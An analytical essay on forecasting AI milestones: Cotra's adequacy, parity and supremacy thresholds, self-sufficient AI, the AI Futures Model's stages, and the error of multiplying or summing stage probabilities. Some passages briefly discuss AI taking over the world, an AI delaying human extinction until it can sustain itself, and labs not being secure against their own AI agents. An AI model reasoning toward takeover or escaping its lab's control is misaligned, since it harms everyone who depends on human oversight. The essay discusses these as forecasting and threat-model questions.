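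The automated coder is very nearly the same milestone as parity for coding, since both tests compare a lab that has only AI with a lab that has only people. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, makes the comparison more concrete by asking whether a lab would lose more by firing everyone or by going back to the AI of 2020. He thinks the automated coder will probably arrive before parity in AI research as a whole. Coding is only part of that research, and AI is better at coding than at choosing what to try. This order is based on AI's observed strengths, and AI with superb research taste but mediocre coding could in principle reach parity in research as a whole first.

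Cotra earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point where firing a lab's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. She places this somewhat beyond parity, which is reasonable for a lab that relies heavily on AI, but the definitions don't require that order. A lab whose progress would slow by 20% without its staff and by 10% without its AI would meet the 25% threshold without having reached parity.

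### The six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories that make them, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She chose these two because they will probably set the pace for every other sector.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI was close to adequacy at AI research and would not have been shocked to learn that it was already there. Without people, teams of AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks, but tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it, so the milestone might pass unnoticed. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

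Greenblatt reports that Cotra's median dates for parity are early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. Because the thresholds have a logical order, her median for production adequacy should be mid-2032 or earlier, and her median for production supremacy should be mid-2032 or later.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028, perhaps already passed | No later than mid-2032 |
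| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | No earlier than mid-2032 |

Greenblatt's median forecasts are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity. His definition of production parity is more demanding because it also covers everything needed to win a war.

Planned Obsolescence describes production supremacy as a very late milestone. Cotra thinks AI and robots would need such a wide range of skills to reach it that people would also be worse than useless in almost any contest with a measurable physical result, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. Every country would depend on an automated military, and AI would easily be able to take over the world. Her inference from production to other physical contests is plausible, but it depends on how broad the skills are, so it is weaker than the inference from parity to adequacy.

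### Why research might come before production

The definitions don't require research to come before production. Robots could in principle build and run data centers without people even if the AI never improved. Cotra expects research to come first because it would help with the rest. At research parity, millions of AI researchers would join a field that now has thousands of human ones. They would soon produce AI that learns new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

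This is a causal argument, and it depends a good deal on why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that the robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI research could supply. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks their bodies are also far behind. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and nobody will pay for a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable prototype and the 100 million or more cheap, durable robots that would be needed.

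Robot production is growing quickly, but Epoch AI notes that it started from tiny numbers and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. The growth is only weak evidence for Cotra's view, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million.

Lee also doubts that AI would have the practical knowledge that workers never write down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first point weakens the case for a strict order, since companies could train AI for factory work while people still ran the research.

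Production could reach adequacy first if research proved unusually hard to automate. When Greenblatt tested AI in spring 2026, it did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on large software projects whose results were easy to check. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas. Production might also speed up research, because researchers need chips for experiments. Research still seems more likely to reach adequacy first, because the automation of physical work has further to go.

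### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed in Planned Obsolescence that *self-sufficient AI* replace the vague "AGI" as a milestone. A self-sufficient AI population consists of AI systems and their chips, power plants, factories and robots, and could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair what broke, mine quartz for new chips, and find other materials and sources of power when the old ones ran out. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years below 10%, gives a median estimate of fifty years, and thinks it may never happen.

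Self-sufficiency implies adequacy in AI production and is a slightly stronger condition. Adequacy requires only that some production would continue if people were removed from the sectors that build and run AI. Self-sufficiency requires that growth would continue if people were removed from all work, including at any distant supplier overlooked in defining those sectors.

Weaker versions of AI self-sufficiency also have a logical order, because an AI population that needs no people also meets any standard that allows it some human help. Cotra asked about one sustained by a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear head cameras and take directions from AI through earpieces. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but that it would need tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site, at a mine in Chile for example,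 when a robot gets stuck.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency partly because it bears on human extinction. AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would soon shut down too. An AI planning to survive would therefore have reason to avoid causing extinction before that stage, but it could still do so if it miscalculated. Cotra also warns that AI might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, so self-sufficiency is a poor signal for when to start taking precautions.

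In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, 5% for top-expert-dominating AI and 2.5% for self-sufficient AI, according to a summary of her predictions from Planned Obsolescence. The falling probabilities suggest that she expects the stages in that order, but only part of the order is logically necessary. Self-sufficient AI would need to be very good at engineering and science, but it could survive without matching the best human novelists or trial lawyers.

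AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI in a data center could direct people through laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Someone tracking progress toward self-sufficiency by counting humanoid robots would miss this route.

### Stages of spread

Even AI with every skill it needed would not be self-sufficient if people still did all the repairs at power plants, so self-sufficiency depends on how AI is deployed as well as on what it can do. Cotra counts this as an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself quickly once it can, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

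Sarma and colleagues treat ability and spread as separate stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* begins when companies have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a significant scale. Tests can give evidence that an ability exists, though laboratory tests may miss broad abilities. Usage figures can show deployment, and economic statistics can show many of the effects on society.

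A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because a new technology can take decades to affect the economy. After factories first adopted electricity, it took two to four decades for whole industries to become noticeably more productive. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and capable AI might help with its own deployment.

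Capability has to come before deployment, because no company can deploy an ability that doesn't exist. Deployment normally comes before transformation because it causes it, but transformation can come first. A government could use a single unreleased system to break into a rival's military networks, which would change relations between the two countries before any ordinary business had access to the system. Jobs could also change before deployment if employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

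### Do AI systems develop in a regular sequence?

According to one conjecture, AI systems acquire abilities in a regular developmental sequence, much as children do. Language models seem to learn grammar before meaning. An AI that learned by moving through simulated rooms might learn that hidden objects still exist at about the same stage of development as young animals and children do. If the sequence held all the way to general intelligence, forecasters could tell how far AI had progressed and which abilities it still lacked.

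The main difficulty with using the sequence of childhood development to order AI's stages is that the order probably depends on what the AI learns from. A model trained mostly on text can write a good essay despite having a poor sense of space, whereas children normally develop a sense of space first. Since leading developers have built on language models instead of training AI in simulated worlds, the childhood sequence is a doubtful guide to what comes next.

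Researchers could check the conjecture by training many models and recording when each first passed fixed tests of, say, five abilities. Five abilities can appear in 120 orders, so two models that acquired them in random order would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching. Researchers would need several tests of each ability, since an easy test of a late ability could make it appear to come early. They could then repeat the experiment with models of different sizes, designs and training data.

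Consistent results would still show only that abilities appear in a certain order. To test whether later abilities depend on an early one, researchers could withhold the material that teaches the early ability and see whether the later ones still appear. If models trained on text and models trained in simulated rooms developed abilities in the same order, forecasters would have some reason to expect that order in new kinds of AI. If only the text models shared that order, it might just reflect how text is written.

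## How a sequence of stages is turned into dates and probabilities

A forecaster who knows the order of the stages still needs one date and the length of each gap to say when the last milestone will arrive. If t₀ is today and g₁, g₂, …, gₙ are the gaps before each successive milestone, the last one arrives at

T = t₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ.

The hypothetical forecaster described at the start reaches 2040 by dating the coding stage to 2027 and adding gaps of two, one and ten years. If she learns that coding will take until 2029 and changes nothing else, all her subsequent dates become two years later.

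Adding up the gaps between stages is easy when each gap is a single number. But when forecasters are unsure of the gaps, adding up a typical value for each one can give a badly wrong total.

### Why medians do not add

Suppose two gaps remain before a milestone, and each will last one year with probability 0.6 or five years with probability 0.4. The median length of each gap is one year, but the median of the total depends on whether their lengths are related.

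| Total wait | Gaps independent | Gaps always the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 36% | 60% |
| 6 years | 48% | 0% |
| 10 years | 16% | 40% |
| Median | 6 years | 2 years |
| Mean | 5.2 years | 5.2 years |

Suppose a forecast has two gaps between stages, each with a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting five. The median of each gap is one year, so the medians sum to two years. If the gaps are independent, both are short only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the median total is six years. If they are always both short or both long, the median total is two years. The mean total is 5.2 years in both cases, because means add and each gap averages 2.6 years. If a forecaster publishes only the median of each gap, readers can't work out the median of the total.

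The most likely values don't add either. One year is the most likely length of each gap, but if the gaps are independent, the most likely total is six years. A scenario written by asking at each point what will most probably happen next therefore tends to finish too early, because a gap can be far longer than usual but can't be shorter than zero.

Real gaps probably fall somewhere between the two cases. A chip shortage, for instance, would slow AI both before and after it automates coding. In the example, linking the gaps brings the median forward by four years but also raises the chance of a ten-year wait from 16% to 40%, so a planner who looked only at the median would miss the increased chance of a long wait.

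Forecasters usually turn a sequence of stages into dates and probabilities by simulation. A computer draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as the growth of computing power, calculates the date of every milestone from those values, and repeats the process thousands of times. The median date for a milestone is the one by which half of the runs have reached it. Each draw applies to a whole run, so a run with few chips has slow progress throughout. The simulation still omits any link between stages that the modeller didn't think of.

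### Davidson's gap from 20% to 100%

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* was an early attempt to calculate the gap between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson measured the gap in *effective compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A lab doubles its effective compute if it uses twice as many operations, or if it finds a method that gets the same result from half as many. Davidson's central guess was that AI that could do all cognitive tasks would take about ten thousand times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of them.

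Closing that gap of four powers of ten would take four years at a rate of one per year. But AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks can do some of the work of improving AI, so the pace should rise. If the first two powers of ten took a year each and the last two took six months each, closing the gap would take three years. Davidson thought there was about an even chance that it would take less than that.

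According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a later model, Davidson's model divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The share of tasks AI could do and the computing power available for running AI and for experiments determined how much research got done. This research made algorithms more efficient, though each improvement took more effort than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. More efficient algorithms and larger training runs raised effective compute, which let AI take over more tasks, and the cycle repeated.

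Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with his preferred settings, but with data from the years since, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains most of the difference in a retrospective quoted by a commenter under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the scenario. Cotra and Davidson had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. At 30% a year, algorithms take almost nine years to become ten times as efficient, and at 200% they take about two. Davidson had listed this rate separately, so other people could replace it and keep the rest of the model.

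### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model keeps a feedback loop but estimates the distance to AGI from tests of what AI can do, whereas Cotra and Davidson based their estimates on the human brain. Its three stages use the same equations and are divided at the points where new effects become important.

Stage 1 ends with the automated coder. The calculation starts by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an automated coder would need. The model then adjusts the trend for limits on chips, investment, hiring or energy, which could flatten it, and for AI's own help with research, which could steepen it. AI Futures Project also expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. By default, therefore, the curve steepens even without AI's help with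 research.

Stage 2 runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher and depends mostly on research taste. A lab with enough chips for 100 experiments a month might learn something useful from five of them. If the chips are always busy, faster coding can't increase the number of experiments, but better taste could raise the number of useful ones from five to ten, which would double the lab's progress on the same chips.

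The stage is shorter if AI already has good research taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly as the lab does more research. It is also shorter if automated coding greatly speeds up research, which depends on how much a shortage of computing power limits the lab's experiments.

Stage 3 begins once AI does all the research. Coding hardly matters by then because chips are the scarce resource, and the question is whether better research taste alone can keep progress accelerating. Each doubling of AI's abilities takes more research than the one before, because ideas get harder to find. But each doubling also improves AI's taste, so the lab learns more from every experiment. If the improvement in taste is the stronger effect, the doublings keep getting faster, which the group calls a *taste-only singularity*. Otherwise, the doublings slow down, and the lab needs more computing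 power to reach superintelligence.

A small difference between the two effects can change the outcome a great deal. If the first doubling takes four months, eight doublings take about 17 months when each takes 80% as long as the one before, but more than six and a half years when each takes 125% as long. So in the simulations, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence can take anywhere from a few months to much longer, and in some runs progress stalls. Even the fastest runs eventually level off, because the model includes a limit on intelligence.

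The gaps are also correlated in the model. In a run where taste improves quickly, Stages 2 and 3 both tend to be short, so adding their separate medians would give the wrong date for superintelligence.

The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about and a possible shortage of training data. He also raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo thought this was the best available model of how AI could automate its own research, but he trusted its takeoff forecasts less than its date for the automated coder.

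His caution seems justified, since changes to the equations had already moved the dates more than events had. The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's *AI 2027* model, and the group attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research. Only some of the inputs are based on data, and the rest are guesses.

The August 2026 version added a delay that the group had overlooked. A lab benefits fully from a better algorithm only after training a new model with it, so very fast takeoffs became less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, then adjusted the gap between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in the individual runs. As Lifland and colleagues describe, he gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months, in case real research has slow steps that the model lacks. He also gave each run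 a maximum gap of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, because AI would probably speed up chip production too. He then added each run's gap to its date for the automated coder and weighted the runs to match his own forecast for that milestone, which produced a distribution of dates for top-expert-dominating AI.

### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group had evidence that its model's forecasts had been too slow. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at 1.9 times its earlier pace and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

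One response was to keep the model and discard the runs that didn't fit. In the runs that had reached 1.7x by November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. These runs are unusual in that AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Selecting them corrects bad guesses about the inputs but can't correct a mistake in the equations, so the group also tried several simpler methods.

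| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

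The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) highlights the spread in such results, which is more than a year from first to last. The first date moves later if the runs must also match a second estimate, a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026. The methods share evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker support for that year than five independent results would be.

The authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

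These forecasts, like those from August, leave out any deliberate slowdown, so a prediction of what will actually happen has to include that possibility. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. The difference matters here because the post urges companies to pause or slow down.

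Lifland and colleagues looked for their error in both the values they had chosen and the structure of the model, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is not quite an automated coder. Research taste is another plausible source of the error, because it is already so good in the runs that fit. In August, Halstead had pointed to early results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. He noted that the group wasn't using taste to forecast the automated coder.

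It is also possible that the 1.7x figure is too high and the model was less wrong than it appeared. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument starts from a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

By this formula, a lab would need about 2.6 times as much effective labour to make software improve 1.7 times as fast without more computing power. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up progress. Tadepalli calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half once those chips are counted. That would put the AI-driven speed-up below about 1.45x.

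This argument deserves some weight, but Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and gives no figure for its actual purchases. And if Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI arguably also caused the acceleration from those chips, though indirectly.

Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also objects that METR's report has no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI. Someone who gives the first a 70% chance by the end of 2027 and the second a 50% chance must think that, if the first arrives by then, there is about a 71% chance that the second will too. Many people who expect AGI later think the delay will come at this step, because AI may need data from fields outside AI research that labs can only collect slowly.

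AI Futures Project described its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. If one gap between stages turns out to be shorter than expected, the forecast final date moves earlier by the time saved on that gap. It moves earlier still only if there is some reason to think the other gaps will be shorter too.

### A scenario as a measuring rod

Kokotajlo also uses a method that requires no theory of what drives progress. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario with dates and later checks whether events are following roughly the same course. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates to match. If events move at v times the scenario's speed, a milestone that the scenario puts s years after publication will arrive s/v years after publication.

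This method, with v at 75% for *AI 2027*, gave mid-2027 as the date for the automated coder. That value of v is within the August range of 70% to 90%. Lifland and colleagues add that a v of 60% would give early 2028. In the scenario, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, so at 75% of that pace it would take about 16 months.

The calculation changes the scenario's overall pace but keeps the order of events and the relative lengths of the gaps between them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says a separate takeoff forecast helped set the gaps between automated coding, automated research and superintelligence. If that forecast was wrong about the gaps, stretching the scenario stretches the error too. The speed may also change along the way, because if AI automates coding later, it also starts helping with research later.

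A speed below 100% was not far from what the authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander advised readers to treat the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. At 75% speed, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive in late 2028, close to his median at the time and earlier than some co-authors' medians.

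The section of *AI 2027* about early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was accurate. The section about mid-2026 was much less accurate. By August, Lifland and colleagues had found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power for them, as it does in the scenario. The leading American lab in the scenario is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. Lifland and colleagues thought that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of this standard because neither was secure against its own AI agents, though the labs might be doing better at protecting their model weights. Their largest numerical error was about public attention. The survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI, although they thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year before.

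Some of these events may just be late. If events move at 75% of the scenario's speed, August 2026 corresponds to about April 2026 in the scenario, and the events of mid-June wouldn't be due until November. The absence of the Chinese merger in August was therefore weak evidence against it. But a forecaster could excuse any missing event this way for a while, so they should say in advance how late an event can be before it counts as a miss.

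The estimated speed also depends on the measure. In August, AI's speed-up of software research lagged far behind the scenario's other measures, but in November, after METR's report, a closely related measure was ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues had used their model to reproduce the scenario's trend. 凤凰网 reports that the reproduction reached a 1.7x speed-up only in about April 2027, five months later than the date they estimated for the real world.

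Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and reached the opposite conclusion. At an 80% success rate, the tasks AI can do in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as those it can do inside OpenAI, a gap of nearly seven doublings, and 114 times as long as those inside Google. Part of the difference must come from the kind of task, since work inside a company is messier than a benchmark. But Naam also found that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than in the scenario, and messiness alone doesn't explain that. Before using the scenario to date a milestone, a forecaster has to decide which of these measures is most relevant to that milestone.

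### Multiplying across stages

A detailed scenario is bound to be wrong somewhere, because the chance that several things all happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the team tried to choose likely answers to the big questions but had to fill in many details that were individually improbable. Speaking from memory, he gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the specific goals that the AI has in the scenario.

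A story that chooses the most likely event at every step can still be more likely wrong than right. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any single month, the most likely outcome is that nothing strange happens. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one strange event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%, so a story without any is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

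For steps that must all happen, the rule is

P(all n steps) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given all the others).

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps gives 0.6% if each is 0.6 and 35% if each is 0.9. Raising each probability by half makes the result 58 times as large, so small errors in the same direction make the final estimate far too high or too low.

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at about the cost of human labor or less. They list ten conditions and estimate the chance of meeting each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones were met.

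| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
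| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Most of the reduction comes from the first five conditions, which multiply to about 1%. The chance of avoiding all five possible disasters and obstructions at the end is 38%. If the answer is far too low, the error is probably in the estimates for the first five conditions.

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

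Yudkowsky thought that people who do this make several mistakes. They hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, and they leave out other routes to the same result. Most importantly, when they estimate the later stages, they fail to imagine properly that the earlier ones have already happened. If Trump survived the first few stages, that would show that Silver had misunderstood Republican voters, and the later stages should then look much easier.

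The last mistake can be very large. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 30% chance. Before any step is attempted, each has a 60% chance, and multiplying these gives 0.6%. But the chance of completing all ten steps is 35% if the problem is easy and almost zero if it is hard, so the correct answer is about 17%. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, which raises the probability of the next step. The first step has a 60% chance, the second has a 75% chance given the first, the third has an 84% chance given the first two, and the probabilities for later steps approach 90%.

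People who defend multiplying the stages' probabilities reply that the rule is a theorem. If ten things must all happen, a critic can't dismiss the product just because it is small. People also tend to make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Calling a calculation a multiple-stage fallacy therefore doesn't refute it. A critic has to say which condition is unnecessary or which probability is too low, and an itemized list makes that easy.

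Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked for the chance of each condition given the earlier ones, so they avoided the crudest form of the mistake. But by the third condition, AI can already do the work and learns faster than people. Such AI could help make itself cheaper to run and could help design robots and chip factories, so their estimates of 16%, 60% and 46% for those three conditions look low. Raising them to 60%, 80% and 80% makes the total almost nine times as high, from 0.4% to about 3.5%, but a critic who accepts the other numbers still has to think the kind of AGI they describe is unlikely by 2043. Anyone forecasting a superhuman AI researcher can leave out the condition about robots, because such a researcher doesn't need them.

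Forecasters can also underestimate the chance of meeting a deadline if they give each stage a fixed share of the time, because a quick stage can make up for a slow one. In the earlier example, two independent gaps each last one year with probability 0.6 and five years with probability 0.4. The chance of meeting a six-year deadline is 84%, because the total exceeds six years only if both gaps last five years, which has a 16% chance. A forecaster who allowed three years for each gap would multiply 0.6 by 0.6 and get 36%.

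## Which large change from AI comes first

Most of the milestones in these sequences are AI capabilities. People outside the field will mainly notice AI's effects, such as lost jobs, new medicines or widespread and convincing disinformation, and those effects could come in many different orders. Forethought argued in December 2025 that the order is at least as useful to know as the dates, because early changes shape later ones.

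Early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have when later changes arrive. For example, if AI first puts a tenth of workers out of a job, the politicians who later deal with superintelligence may have won office by promising to restrict AI. Forethought's candidates for an early change include faster economic growth, a surge in research, centralized control of armies, and AI systems that may deserve moral consideration. These changes would build up gradually and overlap, so the first change has to be defined as the first to cross a chosen threshold.

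### Three paths to AGI

On the path that Forethought calls the *silent intelligence explosion*, superintelligence arrives suddenly, and the governments and companies that face AGI are much like today's. Learning to automate safety research becomes more valuable, and preparing a coordinated slowdown may also be worth trying, because it would lengthen the critical period. Preparing for most other changes becomes less valuable, because people could wait for superintelligent help. Waiting only makes sense if the superintelligence is safe, so making it safe becomes the main task.

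In the *turbocharged economy*, broad growth comes first, and people learn by trial and error how to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. By the time AGI arrives, there are more billionaires and trillionaires, many workers have lost their jobs, and AI is a much bigger political issue. It becomes more realistic to pursue plans that need strong political will. Legal rules for AI agents and plans for keeping power balanced if governments can't keep up with companies also become more valuable. Forethought doesn't say which preparations lose value here, but plans that depend on the people now in office are an obvious candidate.

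On the *epistemics first* path, AI changes how people find information, judge it and make decisions together, mostly in the background of search engines, social platforms and negotiations. By the time AGI arrives, people who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large groups may be able to agree on a course of action. This makes ambitious plans for coordination more valuable and plans that rely on today's ways of making collective decisions less so. It also becomes more important to find out which AI assistants mislead their users. Part of this path already exists, since the best AI systems came close to professional forecasters in the Metaculus comparison of summer 2026, but better forecasts don't help much until people with power act on them.

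The order of the changes can matter more than their date. Suppose a funder can pay for either tools that automate safety research or a legal framework for AI agents. The tools are worth 10 on the silent path and 4 on the economic path, while the framework is worth 1 on the silent path and 9 on the economic path. If the two paths are equally likely, the tools are the better choice because they are worth 7 on average and the framework is worth 5. A funder who knew the path in advance could pick the better project each time and would get 9.5 on average.

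A more exact date for AGI doesn't help the funder choose if both projects will be finished long before it arrives. But if the framework takes six years and AGI is three years away, the framework will come too late to be useful, and the funder should choose the tools whichever change comes first. Forethought's claim therefore seems right when there is time to finish either project, and weaker when there may not be.

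### The case for attending only to AGI

Forethought argues that the right preparations for AGI are different on the silent path than on the other paths. It concludes that people who ignore the earlier changes and prepare only for AGI, because they think it matters most, are implicitly betting on something close to the silent path.

There are two main arguments for making the bet anyway. One is that progress toward AGI will be too fast for other technologies to develop and spread first. The other is that work done now would matter most on the silent path, where the stakes are very high, few other people would be paying attention, and the world would be familiar enough to plan for.

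Forethought counters the argument from speed by arguing that today's AI seems nearly good enough to cause large changes, and that technology rarely advances in large jumps. The essay's newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that about a billion people were using chatbots every week only three years after ChatGPT's launch. Some tools can also have wide effects with few users. If a handful of newsrooms relied on an excellent AI forecaster, millions of readers would benefit without using it themselves.

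Forethought finds the specific projects proposed for the silent path underwhelming, though it admits that this judgement is subjective. It also sees extra leverage in working on the first large change, because only people alive before that change can work on it, and they can predict it better than later ones. Vast numbers of AI researchers may soon redo any work done now on later problems.

The argument from speed looks stronger in December 2026 than it did a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a lab's researchers to arrive in 2027, which leaves little time for other changes to come first. The argument still doesn't justify preparing only for AGI, because most forecasters give later dates a substantial probability.

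### Changing the order

If one order is safer than another, people might be able to bring about the safer one. Forethought suggests investing more in some technologies than others, and speeding up or slowing down their adoption. It would particularly like tools for reasoning and coordination to arrive before superintelligence, so that people have them when they face the hardest decisions.

Whether this can work depends on how far apart the two changes would otherwise be. Suppose good coordination tools are four years away and an intelligence explosion is three. Developing the tools 50% faster would produce them in two years and eight months, before the explosion. If the explosion is only one year away, the tools would have to be developed more than four times as fast to come first.

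BioNTech offers some precedent for reversing the order in which uses of a technology arrive. It spent its early years mostly on cancer treatments, but its first approved product was a COVID-19 vaccine. The pandemic had brought money, trial volunteers and fast regulators to a use that had been low on its list. But nobody feared the cancer treatments, so it didn't matter if work on the vaccine sped them up too. With AI, a model better at helping diplomats negotiate may also be better at AI research. Forethought's proposal therefore works best for products built on existing models, and much less well for products that need a more capable model.

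Slowing the other side of the race looks harder. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A charity can't outspend that, but it might still get a useful tool to governments a year sooner, because the tool could run on models that labs have already paid for.

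The claim that people can change the order is therefore plausible for changes that are close together in time and don't depend on the same advances. Forethought gives no worked example of how much money would reverse a particular order, so the cost is unknown.

### Research first or the whole economy first

The largest disagreement about order is whether AI will transform research before it transforms ordinary work. Many people, including Cotra, expect research to come first and to help automate other work. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* describes this view as a narrative of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett rejected this view in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

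They start from how little past growth came from research. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that public and private research contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. On their argument, AI would therefore create the most value by automating ordinary work.

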